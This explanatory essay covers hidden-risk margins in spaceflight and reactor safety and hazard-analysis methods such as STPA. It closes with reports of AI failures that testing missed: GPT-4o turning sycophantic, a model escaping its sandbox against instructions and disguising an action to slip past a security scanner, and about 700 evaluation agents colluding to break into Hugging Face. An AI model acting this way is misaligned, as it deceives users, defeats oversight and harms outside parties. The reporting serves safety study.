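| 1982 | J. H. Wiggins Company, from engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
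| 1983 | R. K. Weatherwax, with more use of failure data | about 1 in 35 |
| 1995 | NASA, in a PRA of limited scope | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | An unpublished analysis similar to the one from 1995 | 1 in 234 |
| 2003–2010 | Full PRAs after the loss of Columbia | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |

In a 2014 version of their paper, Benjamin and colleagues wrote 1 in 161 instead of 1 in 61, so one of the two figures is probably a misprint.

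*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used 30 years of flight experience and the latest probabilistic risk assessment to work out the actual risk at earlier dates. *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) quotes the results as 1 in 12 for the first flight and 1 in 90 for one of the last. Over the same period, the chance of a fatal software error during ascent fell from 1 in 600 to 1 in 4,400.

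These hindsight figures are uncertain. A news report on collectSPACE, apparently describing an earlier version of the analysis, put the odds of losing the Shuttle at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. At those odds, NASA should have expected to lose between two and three Shuttles in its first 25 flights, but it lost one. The chance of losing at most one was about 25%, so the record is compatible with the figures but doesn't confirm them.

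Compared with a true risk of 1 in 10, Weatherwax's estimate was too low by a factor of 3.5 and the Wiggins estimate by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Neither was a full PRA. To find K, one of the study's authors reconstructed Hamlin's list of accident scenarios as if nobody had learned from the two accidents. He replaced the probabilities of a debris strike and of a catastrophic booster failure with present-day values. The total risk came out at about five times the known risk just before the Challenger accident, and about three times before the 87th flight.

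### The first flights of new rockets

Rockets fail often enough for analysts to count the failures directly. Benjamin and colleagues compiled the records of 19 launch systems that first flew between 1957 and 1998. Five of the 19 first launches failed. Fifteen of the systems had flown at least five times by 1999. Across the first five launches of each, 21 of 75 failed (28%), compared with about 7% of all 3,665 launches.

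This comparison somewhat exaggerates the improvement. The Russian Soyuz and Molniya rockets made 43% of all the launches but only five of the 75 early ones, so the long-run average mostly reflects a few heavily used rockets. If we give equal weight to each of the 14 systems that flew more than five times, the failure rate falls from 27% in the first five launches to about 9% afterwards, a factor of three instead of four.

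Nor does this factor equal K, because engineers also reduce the risks they already know about. Most of these programmes had no PRA to show how large the known risks were, so the study inferred the division from the way each rocket's failure rate fell:

| Rocket | How engineers developed it | K at first | Later fall in known risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soyuz and Molniya | Under extreme time pressure early in the Cold War | about 10 | 2.0 times |
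| Atlas | From scratch, under moderately strong time pressure | about 3 | 1.6 times |
| Delta | From the earlier Thor, replacing unreliable parts | about 1 | 1.7 times |

Delta began with a K of about 1 because Thor launches had already exposed most of the surprises. Thor failed on five of its ten launches in its first year. These values are rougher than the Shuttle's. The study estimated each rocket's early failure rate from the number of launches it took to reach ten failures. Atlas reached ten in 19 launches, a failure rate of 53%. Other analysts applied other methods to the same data and got both higher and lower rates.

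### Reactor core melts

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put the risk of a core melt at a US commercial reactor at 1 in 20,000 per year. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years, with core melts at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one accident in 5,000 reactor-years, or about four times the rate the study estimated for US reactors.

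Benjamin and colleagues count only Fukushima as a known risk. Operators set off the Chernobyl accident through mistaken actions that risk analyses of the time did not cover. The calculation was reasonable for the kinds of accident it included. Without Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which were of kinds it left out, the rate falls to about 1 in 15,000, close to the prediction.

But three accidents are too few to estimate the ratio precisely. At the predicted rate, the expected number was 0.75, and the chance of three or more was about 4%. A standard 95% interval for K runs from about 0.8 to 12. The count is also disputable. The study counts Fukushima as one accident because it had one initiating event, but counting its three meltdowns separately would raise K to between 6 and 7. Chernobyl might not belong in a test of a prediction about US reactors.

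The study also suggests that K was higher at first. Two of the accidents happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, which gives a ratio of 10. But choosing a period that ends soon after an accident tends to make the rate look high.

### Reliability growth

In 1964 J. T. Duane published a simple rule for how fast a failure rate falls as people correct faults, based on aircraft and electrical equipment. He divided the total running time by the number of failures so far to get the average time between failures, and plotted this against the running time. On logarithmic scales the points fell on a straight line, which means that

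θ = θ₀ × (T / T₀)^β,

where θ is the average time between failures up to time T, and θ₀ is the average up to an earlier time T₀. The exponent β measures how fast the equipment improves. Because the average includes the bad early period, the current time between failures is longer, at θ / (1 − β).

Suppose that a machine fails ten times in its first 100 hours, so θ₀ is 10 hours, and that β is 0.5. After 10,000 hours,

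θ = 10 × (10,000 / 100)^0.5 = 100 hours.

After 100 hours of running, the machine was failing about once every 20 hours. It has now run for 10,000 hours and failed 100 times in all. It fails about once every 200 hours, so a hundred times as much running has made it ten times as reliable.

Everett and Dezfuli (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Reliability Growth Modeling Using the SpaceX Falcon 9*, cite a US government handbook that puts β, a measure of how quickly the failure rate falls with running time, between 0.3 and 0.6 for nearly all improvement programmes. Halving the failure rate takes about ten times the running time when β is 0.3 and about three times when it is 0.6. Everett and Dezfuli estimated β at 0.41 for the Shuttle and 0.50 for the Atlas V and Delta IV rockets.

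In the margin study, Benjamin and colleagues fitted a different curve to the Shuttle, Atlas, Delta and Soyuz-Molniya records. In their version the total risk falls by a fixed proportion on each flight:

risk on flight n = initial risk × e^(−0.018n).

The risk halves about every 40 flights. The similar rate across programmes has been attributed to engineers' common policy of changing the design or operation to remove any unknown or underappreciated risk that a flight revealed.

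The two rules disagree most about the early flights. The table shows the remaining risk as a share of the risk on the first flight, using a β of 0.45, which Everett and Dezfuli took as typical of rockets:

| Flight | Halving about every 40 flights | Duane's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 93% | 48% |
| 40 | 50% | 19% |
| 125 | 11% | 11% |

The launch records show no sign of the rapid early improvement in the right-hand column. Among the 15 systems with at least five launches, four of the 15 first launches failed (27%), as did 17 of the 60 second through fifth launches (28%). The sample is too small to reject Duane's rule, but a company would be unwise to count on its rocket being much safer by the fifth flight.

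The smooth exponential curve does not fit the Shuttle well either. It implies that the risk fell by about a third over the first 25 flights, but Hamlin found that the risk did not fall appreciably in that time because nobody had dealt with its main causes. The risk then changed in steps. It fell by about 40% after the Challenger redesign, rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the external tank's foam and more debris began to hit the orbiter, and fell by about 35% after the changes that followed Columbia.

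The number of flights is a poor measure of reliability growth. The Shuttle's early flights revealed damage to the O-rings, for example, but the risk did not fall because NASA kept accepting the damage. The exponential curves are also weaker evidence than they look. All four have the same exponent, 0.018, which would be unlikely if each curve had been fitted independently.

### How much margin to add

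Benjamin and colleagues turned their results into guidelines for systems that have not yet operated. If a PRA gives a loss probability of 1 in 500 (0.002) and the margin ratio is 4, the missed risks add 4 × 0.002 = 0.008, for a total of 0.010, or 1 in 100. An agency that will tolerate at most a 1 in 100 chance of loss on the first flight should therefore require a calculated figure of 1 in 500 or better.

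| Margin ratio | Conditions | A calculated 1 in 500 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, with signs that the risk has levelled off | 1 in 500 |
| About 1 | At most mild time pressure, safety ahead of cost and schedule, inclusive management, and no significantly new technology, scale or tight coupling | 1 in 250 |
| About 2 | Moderate time pressure, cost and schedule at least equal to safety, fairly hierarchical management, and new technology or scale | 1 in 167 |
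| About 2 | Significant time pressure and new technology or scale, but safety comes first and management is inclusive | 1 in 167 |
| About 4 | Significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least equal to safety, fairly hierarchical management, and new technology or scale | 1 in 100 |
| Up to 9 | Extreme time pressure, cost or schedule well ahead of safety, very hierarchical management, and technology or scale well beyond experience | 1 in 50 |

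The study gives 4 as a typical value of K for a complex system with little or no operating experience. Data on other equipment point to similar values. Duane's hydromechanical devices failed up to 12 times as often at first as when mature, and US Army systems up to six times as often. The study attributes a factor of 2 in each case to better technology, which leaves K at about 6 for the hydromechanical devices and 3 for the Army systems.

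The guidelines apply only to a full probabilistic risk assessment whose results agree with experience of similar systems. Multiplying a careless estimate by five does not make it reliable. The lower Wiggins figure for the Shuttle, 1 in 10,000, would have become 1 in 2,000, when the true risk was about 1 in 10.

Managers already make this kind of correction to budgets, and space programmes routinely hold a reserve for cost overruns. Adjusted for inflation, Apollo cost about three times its first estimate, Hubble 3.3 times and the Shuttle 4.6 times, according to figures the study took from Wikipedia. A missing safety margin is easier to overlook than a missing cost reserve, because overruns show up while the project is under way but nobody can observe a loss probability.

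### What the factor of four measures

The guidelines rest on very few systems. Each of the non-zero ratios comes mainly from one launch vehicle, and one of the two rows with a ratio of 2 describes an imaginary Shuttle that had the post-Columbia improvements from the start. The descriptions of each programme's management and time pressure were also written after its outcome was known. A better test would have people rate new programmes in advance and then compare the ratings with the failures that follow.

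The categories also leave a lot to judgement. A programme's ratio can rise from 2 to 4 because somebody calls its time pressure "significant" instead of "moderate". The Delta row's margin ratio of 1 is more cautious than the evidence implies, since a K of 1 corresponds to a ratio of 0.

Another difficulty is that the Shuttle's K of 5 measures how badly NASA judged risks it had already identified, so we can learn little from it about failure modes that nobody had listed. The study classes both Shuttle losses as underappreciated risks. A PRA team that took the O-ring and foam damage seriously could have included both at realistic probabilities, and K would have been much closer to 1.

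The paper attributes the shortage of unknown risks to the Shuttle's fairly mature technology and extensive testing before its first flight. Some risks still went unnoticed. In September 1981, five months after that flight, astronauts were practising an emergency landing in a simulator when all four main flight computers froze and the backup computer successfully took over. Orr traces the fault to software that had already flown. It added little to the total risk because it required the third engine to fail within about a second and a half of the second. When Challenger was lost, the main flight software still contained more than 300 errors that were found over the next 25 years, though most of them could not have killed a crew.

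The hindsight estimates can also be too low. They include the failure modes that NASA discovered in 30 years, but a dangerous failure mode that never occurred and that nobody thought of is missing from both the total and the known risk.

Analysts do not always underestimate risk before first use. Early estimates of Apollo's risk were alarmingly high and led NASA to abandon numerical risk analysis, a decision that *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* attributes to a wish to avoid public concern. If organisations drop alarming estimates and keep reassuring ones, the remaining estimates will be too low on average, even if the method is sound.

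Given these weaknesses, 4 is a rough default that could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. The evidence that K is usually above 1 is stronger, because it comes from the Shuttle, the reactors and most of the early rockets. Assuming no margin for a complex new system needs more justification than assuming a margin of four.

### Newer rockets

The Falcon 9's record can be used to check forecasts of this kind. Everett and Dezfuli, who co-wrote the margin study, examined the rocket after it had succeeded on 18 flights and failed on the 19th, in 2015. Investigators thought that a steel strut inside an oxygen tank had broken. SpaceX had certified the strut for 10,000 pounds, and it was carrying about 2,000. In later tests of thousands of similar struts, several broke well below their rating because the steel was badly formed. SpaceX stopped using these struts and decided to pull-test every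 replacement before installing it.

Judged by its flight record alone, the rocket seemed to be getting worse, since its only failure was on its latest flight. Everett and Dezfuli combined the record with the growth rates of earlier rockets, and forecast that reliability would rise from 93.8% on the next flight to 95% by the 40th. If the crew capsule could escape between 80% and 90% of failures, as they assumed, the chance of losing a crew during the next ascent would be between 1 in 81 and 1 in 160, compared with NASA's requirement of 1 in 1,000. Even with no more failures, their average estimate of reliability would not reach the 99.3% needed to meet that requirement until flight 129.

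They considered such a run unlikely, but it happened. One Falcon 9 exploded on the launch pad in September 2016 while being fuelled for an engine test, but the next failure in flight came in July 2024, after more than 300 successes. If reliability had stayed at 95%, the chance of no failures from the 20th flight to the 129th would have been about 0.4%. SpaceX evidently improved the rocket faster than the historical record suggested, so an average from older programmes can also be too pessimistic.

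First flights remain risky. Of eight prominent new rockets that first flew between 2022 and 2025, four failed to reach orbit on that flight: Japan's H3 and the American Terran 1 (both 2023), and the German Spectrum and the Australian Eris (both 2025). NASA's Space Launch System (2022), Vulcan and Ariane 6 (both 2024) and New Glenn (2025) succeeded. Because these eight were hand-picked, they can't establish a failure rate, but they give no reason to think that modern design methods have removed the problem. The H3 failed despite its makers' long experience with its predecessors, so such experience doesn't guarantee a successful first flight.

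In the 2014 report that called for a margin on the Space Launch System and Orion, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel pointed out that NASA's *System Safety Handbook* already calls for a "management reserve" between the calculated risk and the maximum acceptable risk. The Space Review's *Déjà vu all over again* describes a later report in which the panel worried that erratic funding would push NASA to meet its schedule at the expense of safety. Such time pressure is one of the conditions that raise the recommended margin. The Space Launch System's successful first flight is weak evidence of how large the margin should have been, because one success was very likely with or without the missed risks.

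## Methods for finding failure modes nobody has listed

A margin allows for risks that analysts missed, but engineers cannot repair a fault until they find it. Some methods help them search for faults before first use by prompting questions they might not think to ask. Engineers can also break or disturb a system on purpose, without deciding in advance which failure to look for.

### HAZOP and guide words

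In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team examines a design one flow or signal at a time. The team applies a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "less" and "reverse", to each one to describe ways it could depart from what the designers intended, then looks for causes and consequences. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) puts the usual team at five or six analysts from different disciplines, with a leader.

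For the cooling water in the earlier pump example, part of the study might look like this:

| Guide word | What it means for the water | A possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| No | No water flows | Both pumps lose their shared power supply |
| Less | Too little water flows | Somebody left a valve half closed |
| Reverse | Water flows backwards | A valve sticks open, and the running pump pushes water back through the idle one |
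| As well as | Something else flows with the water | Debris enters the shared intake |

The earlier fault tree omitted debris because nobody had thought of it. The guide word "as well as" doesn't include debris either, but it prompts the team to ask what else could be in the water, and anyone who has cleaned an intake will probably think of debris. If nobody on the team has that experience, they may write "no credible cause" and move on.

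The method is also slow. Suppose a plant has 200 pipes and signals, and the team applies six guide words to four properties of each. That makes 4,800 questions. At five minutes a question, the team needs 400 hours, or ten working weeks.

Because a HAZOP team looks for departures from the intended design, it may overlook a mistake in that design. Ariane 5's navigation units shut down after an error, as their specification required, so a HAZOP team might not have questioned the shutdown. But applying the guide word "more" to the rocket's horizontal velocity could have led the team to the number that was too large for the software.

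People also tend to dismiss causes that seem impossible. Van Bossuyt, O'Halloran and Arlitt (2019), in *A method of identifying and analyzing irrational system behavior*, want engineers to consider such causes deliberately, especially when they come from a neighbouring system. In one example, the designers of a compressed-air network fit filters because they expect some water and oil to get past the air cleaner. But a tank of acetylene could leak beside the compressor's intake, which the designers do not expect, and send a corrosive gas to every machine on the network.

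Their method uses a standard vocabulary of materials, energy and signals to describe what could cross from one system into another, and then traces how each harmful input could spread. They consider this better than a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) at finding such inputs, partly because PRA analysts often discard combinations of events below a chosen probability. They claim the method identifies all such inputs, but it can find only the kinds its vocabulary covers. They demonstrated it on a fictional network of autonomous vehicles, so its performance on real systems is unknown.

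### STPA on an automatic braking system

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which follows from Nancy Leveson's view of accidents as failures of control, starts from the outcomes people want to avoid. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four stages:

1. The analysts list losses, such as injuries, and hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions.
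2. They draw a control structure, a diagram of the people, teams and programs that control something, with the commands they give and the feedback they receive.
3. They go through each command and look for unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe because nobody gives it when it is needed, because somebody gives it when it does harm, or because its timing or duration is wrong.
4. They work out loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe control action could come about.

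Sulaman and colleagues analysed a car system that warns the driver of a collision and brakes automatically if the driver does not respond. A simplified version shows the stages. The loss is an injury, and the hazard is that the car gets too close to an obstacle to stop in time. A computer receives the distance to the obstacle from a radar and a camera, and reads the position of the brake pedal. It can sound a warning and apply the brakes fully, and the driver can also brake.

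In the third stage, the analysts examine the computer's command to brake:

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing | The car approaches an obstacle and the computer does not brake |
| Given when it does harm | The computer brakes hard on a clear road with a lorry close behind |
| Wrong time | The computer brakes too late to stop |
| Wrong duration | The computer stops braking before the car has slowed enough |

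The last row leads to a scenario in which no part fails. Suppose the designers wanted the driver to have the final say, so the computer stops braking as soon as the driver presses the pedal. A driver hears the warning and presses gently, expecting the computer to add any extra braking needed. The computer correctly detects the press and stops braking, so the car brakes only as hard as the driver presses.

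Let the car be 40 metres from the obstacle and travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). Its stopping distance is its speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration. With full braking at 8 metres per second squared, it stops in

20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres.

With gentle braking at 3 metres per second squared, it would need 67 metres, so it hits the obstacle at

√(20² − 2 × 3 × 40) ≈ 12.6 metres per second, or about 46 km/h.

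Engineers doing a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) would ask what happens if the pedal sensor fails, but in this crash the sensor works. The fault is in the rule for sharing control. The designers could change the rule so that the car always applies the harder of the two braking levels. The analysts would then have to repeat the third stage, because the driver could no longer use the pedal to cancel mistaken braking on a clear road.

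STPA leads analysts to good questions, but they can still answer them badly. In the original design, the system resets when the driver responds to the warning. Sulaman and colleagues rated an unsafe reset signal as negligible because automatic braking would still prevent a collision. This is true only if the system can start braking again after the reset. Boeing's engineers also considered the relevant MCAS failure but dismissed it because they expected pilots to cope.

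### How STPA compares with older methods

Sulaman and colleagues also compared STPA with FMEA on this braking system. One of them did the STPA and another did the FMEA, working from the same documents and taking about the same time. STPA produced 22 hazards and FMEA 21. The paper counts 13 as common to both methods, nine as unique to STPA and eight as unique to FMEA. But its own list matches the 13 common FMEA entries with only 11 STPA entries, because STPA sometimes covered two of them with one. That leaves 11 hazards that only STPA found, and 30 different hazards in all:

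| Who found it | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Both methods | 11 |
| STPA only | 11 |
| FMEA only | 8 |

The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both methods missed. Counted this way, FMEA found 19 hazards, and STPA found 11 of those 19, or 58%. If STPA also found 58% of all the hazards that exist, its 22 imply a total of

22 / 0.58 ≈ 38,

so about eight remain that neither method found. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting the marked ones in the next. The estimate is too low if hazards that are hard to find with one method are also hard to find with the other. It is too high if the methods direct people to different parts of the design, as these two partly do.

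Two of the 11 hazards found only by STPA involved interactions between components, while none of those found only by FMEA did. STPA also gave more detailed causes, such as delayed messages. FMEA has the advantage that analysts rank failures, by multiplying scores for severity, probability and difficulty of detection. Neither analysis found any hazards that Sulaman and colleagues classed as human error, such as a driver braking too gently. They attributed this to the small role people play in the system. Each method had only one analyst, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the analysts.

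In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups and gave them a train door controller, an anti-lock braking system and an aircraft collision-avoidance system to analyse. Each group used each safety analysis method once, on a different system each time, and listed the safety requirements that the software should meet.

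| Method | Average share of the requirements found | Share of the types of requirement covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

The first column gives shares of all the requirements the groups reported, not of a complete list. The shares add up to 100%, so either no two groups found the same requirement or duplicates were counted separately. The experiment therefore cannot show how many requirements only one method found.

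Groups using STPA found about 36% more than those using FMEA, but only about 10% more per minute. The STPA groups used nearly all of their two-hour sessions and might have found more with more time. The results come from nine group reports by students with little experience of safety analysis. One member of the research group was also developing software for STPA, although he took part only in the pilot study.

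Sulaman and colleagues point out that most of the studies reporting the largest advantages for STPA come from people who helped develop it. In one, analysts applied STPA to the H-II Transfer Vehicle, a Japanese cargo spacecraft, and reported that it identified every cause in the existing fault trees, as well as others in the software and system design. In another, on a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over the ocean, STPA produced 19 safety requirements missing from both official analyses.

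However, anyone who analyses a system a second time will probably find something new, whatever the method. To show that the new findings are due to STPA, researchers would need to give a second team the same time and documents and have it use the old method again. They could also plant known faults in a design and count how many each team finds. This would avoid the main problem with all these comparisons, that nobody has a full list of a real system's hazards.

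STPA also has support from people who did not develop it. In a 2014 review for the Finnish research centre VTT, Teikari noted that it had found faults in some systems that traditional methods had missed. A document on the NRC's website cites independent research as evidence that STPA can be more effective than FMEA and fault trees for hazards with systemic causes. Google tried STPA on the reliability of its services. According to Mylius, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That judgement was made in hindsight, but it suggests that a small team can get useful results.

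The evidence supports using several methods more strongly than it supports replacing the old ones. Williams and Clark (2019) report that researchers sponsored by the Electric Power Research Institute concluded that no single method suits the hazards of digital control systems in nuclear plants. Sandia National Laboratories responded by combining STPA with fault trees. In the braking study, the two methods together found 30 hazards, about a third more than STPA alone.

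### Breaking the system or assuming it has failed

When engineers test a part to destruction, they increase the load, or keep repeating it, until the part breaks. They can then compare where it broke first with where they predicted it would, which they can't do if the part survives a test at a fixed load. If it broke in an unexpected place, they probably left something out of the calculation, even if the part was strong enough.

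Investigators did not have to know the Comet's weak point before the tank test, because the test cracked the cabin at the window corners, after far fewer flights than de Havilland had expected. In 2006 a test wing for the Airbus A380 broke at about 1.45 times the greatest load expected in service. The required figure was 1.5, so Airbus strengthened the wing.

Testing to destruction uses up expensive hardware, and testing only a few specimens can miss a rare defect. If one strut in 1,000 is badly made, engineers who break ten have about a 1% chance of finding a bad one. They would have to break about 3,000 for a 95% chance. SpaceX found the weak struts behind its 2015 rocket failure by testing thousands. Engineers also have to choose the test conditions, and pulling on a strut at room temperature may not reveal a weakness that appears only in the cold.

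Fault injection means deliberately causing a fault to see how the rest of the system responds. Engineers have to choose the fault, but they don't have to predict its effects. If Boeing's engineers had fed a false angle of attack into an accurate simulator of the 737 MAX's systems, instead of triggering MCAS alone, the other cockpit alarms would also have appeared, without anyone having to list them.

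Netflix injects faults into its working service with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down servers at random so engineers learn whether the others take over. This is reasonable for a video service that can recover quickly, but not for an aircraft in flight. CERN used a safer form of fault injection after the 2008 accident, putting a heater inside a magnet to check that its new method could detect a bad joint.

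Simulation makes it practical to inject several faults at once. A simulator that runs 1,000 cases a night could disable every pair of 50 subsystems within two nights. It would still miss any interaction its programmers left out.

Engineers can also ask an independent team to assume that the system has already failed and explain why, an exercise the psychologist Gary Klein calls a premortem. On the night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers had to prove that launching was unsafe. A team doing a premortem would have assumed that the Shuttle had been lost and would only have had to suggest how.

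Baruch Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight suggest that imagining a failure, as a team does in a premortem, may help the team notice facts it would otherwise overlook. But a team that must explain a failure will always produce an explanation, so its answers are suggestions for tests, not evidence that the system is unsafe. There is little direct evidence that premortems find more real faults in engineering projects than ordinary reviews do.

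### Applications to AI

Researchers have begun to adapt these methods to AI. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) extends STPA to systems with parts that learn from data, and cites a HAZOP-based method with the same purpose. Mylius applied STPA to frontier AI (the most capable models). He found that AI companies' published safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts as ways to identify hazards, but describe no systematic method.

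He analysed a scenario in which an AI company uses an AI agent for its own research without knowing whether the agent is trustworthy. The loss he examined was the theft of confidential material such as code. His control structure included the agent, the programs that monitor it, and the company's staff. He found hazards that depend on how these work together. For example, people could respond too late or make a decision from wrong information. Testers who examined only the model would be unlikely to find such problems.

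Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that less structured methods may miss, and he recommends it as a check on existing safety work. To measure the benefit, a second team would have to analyse the same scenario without STPA. He also thinks a fixed procedure would let language models take over more of the analysis from human experts.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied an imaginary AI company whose staff use an AI agent to write code. They defined loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop an AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They did not use fault trees or FMEA because both focus on failures of individual parts, and they did not use HAZOP because it assumes a well-defined process in which nobody is working against the designers.

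Instead they used STPA with two related methods. Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) looks for gaps in an early description of how people intend to control a system. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) examines how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause trouble. Each added a different kind of hazard:

| Method | What the analysts examined | Kind of hazard it added |
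|---|---|---|
| STECA | Published safety frameworks and laws | Duties with no named owner, and authority to expand the use of AI without matching authority to restrict it |
| STPA | Commands and feedback between staff, the AI and the code | Correct decisions that take effect too late |
| FRAM | Everyday work with the AI | Safeguards that gradually weaken although no part fails |

STECA alone produced about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. But the researchers worked from public documents, so a duty with no named owner in a published framework may have one inside the company. They also acknowledge that other analysts might have drawn the system differently and found other hazards. They used language models to suggest some of the scenarios, which may have influenced what they considered. FRAM also assumes that variations arise from people and systems doing their best, so it would not cover an AI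 that deliberately worked around its safeguards.

Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank the hazards they found. A ranking would need data on how often each problem occurs and how much harm it does, and AI companies have not published that data. The researchers thought estimates made without it would look more precise than they were. They left the ranking to people inside the companies, who can consult incident records and check which hazards exist.

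## AI failures that testing before release missed

AI companies test each new model before they release it or let their own staff use it. These pre-deployment evaluations are mostly sets of prompts or tasks with a rule for scoring the results. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, described several failures that their evaluations had missed. In some cases the damage happened during an evaluation.

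The companies wrote most of these accounts of their own failures, using records that outsiders cannot see. They have a reason to present each failure as something they caught and fixed, so their claims to have resolved a problem are weaker evidence than their admissions that it occurred.

### GPT-4o, 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a harm that affected one user in 100,000 would have reached about 5,000 people a week.

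OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks made before the update was released. Staff ran the model on fixed sets of prompts in subjects such as mathematics, coding and conversation, and the results generally looked good. Safety evaluations focused on harm a malicious user could do with the model's help. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which compares users' reactions to two versions, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of these checks measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

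Experienced staff also talked to the model. Some were concerned about its tone and style, and some thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the users' favourable reactions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, the scores that determine which answers training encourages. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

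An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 for pleasing the user, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If training gives the second score a weight of w, the totals are

frank answer: 0.8 + 0.5w
flattering answer: 0.7 + 0.9w.

Suppose two separate changes each add 0.2 to w. The frank answer scores higher with either change alone, 0.90 to 0.88, but the flattering answer scores higher with both, 1.06 to 1.00. Engineers who tested each change separately would miss this reversal.

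This resembles the interactions between working parts that destroyed the first Ariane 5. OpenAI had also tested the combined model, but its A/B test measured what users liked, partly through thumbs-up ratings, and ratings of the same kind had helped to train the model. Perkin-Elmer made a similar mistake when it used one faulty instrument both to polish Hubble's mirror and to check it. OpenAI's expert testers were the independent check, but the company discounted their impressions as subjective.

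The testers' unease may look like a clearer warning now than it was at the time. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but it does not say in its account how often testers had doubts about an update that turned out well. Without that count, nobody can tell how much weight their doubts deserved.

OpenAI discovered the problem from early use and user feedback. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. The restoration took about 24 hours. OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also decided that behavioural faults, such as deception or unreliability, could block a release even if staff could not measure them precisely.

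### OpenAI's long-horizon model, 2026

In 2026 OpenAI built a model to work by itself on hard problems for very long periods. When the company began limited, monitored internal use, the model took unwanted actions that the existing evaluations had not revealed (OpenAI, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026).

One task was to find a faster way to train a small language model, the goal of a public contest. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to the company's chat service, but the model followed the contest's instructions, which ask people to submit results on a public website. The model was working in a sandbox, an isolated computer that was supposed to block access to the website. Earlier models had given up, but this one found a way out in about an hour. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later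 record entries cited it.

A short test can miss this kind of persistence. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a gap in the sandbox each time it tries. If it gives up after 50 attempts, it has about a 5% chance of getting out. If it makes 2,000 attempts, the chance is about 86%. Testers who saw only the model that gave up early would probably think the sandbox was secure, even though it is equally weak in both cases.

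Boeing made a comparable mistake when it ended a joint software test of its Starliner capsule before the point in the mission where an engine burn later failed. Likewise, an evaluation that ends after a few minutes cannot show what a model does after several hours.

The model's long tasks also exposed a weakness in OpenAI's permission checks, which judged one action at a time. In one case, a security scanner blocked an action, and the model disguised the action to avoid the scanner, saying so in its reasoning and in its comments to the user. A check on single actions could work correctly at every step and still allow a sequence that was unacceptable as a whole. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is designed to find hazards of this kind.

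OpenAI paused access to the model and built new evaluations from the incidents. It had found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained this one to retain them. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can stop the work. To test the monitor, staff replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

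The replay shows that the safeguards work on failures like those OpenAI had already seen, but provides less evidence about new ones. OpenAI restored limited access, a gradual return to use that resembles commissioning, and reported no serious evasion in the following weeks.

### The attack on Hugging Face, July 2026

OpenAI published that account on July 20, the day it linked its own agents to an attack on another company. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. These agents were taking part in ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. They escaped their sandboxes, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly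 available model, was also involved.

Besides the model, an evaluation includes the sandbox, the instructions, the scoring program and any services the agents can use, and a fault in any of these can cause an accident during the test. The accident at the Large Hadron Collider also happened during a test, which released the energy that did the damage.

OpenAI invited Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to examine the agents' behaviour. After six days of work at the company, they reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

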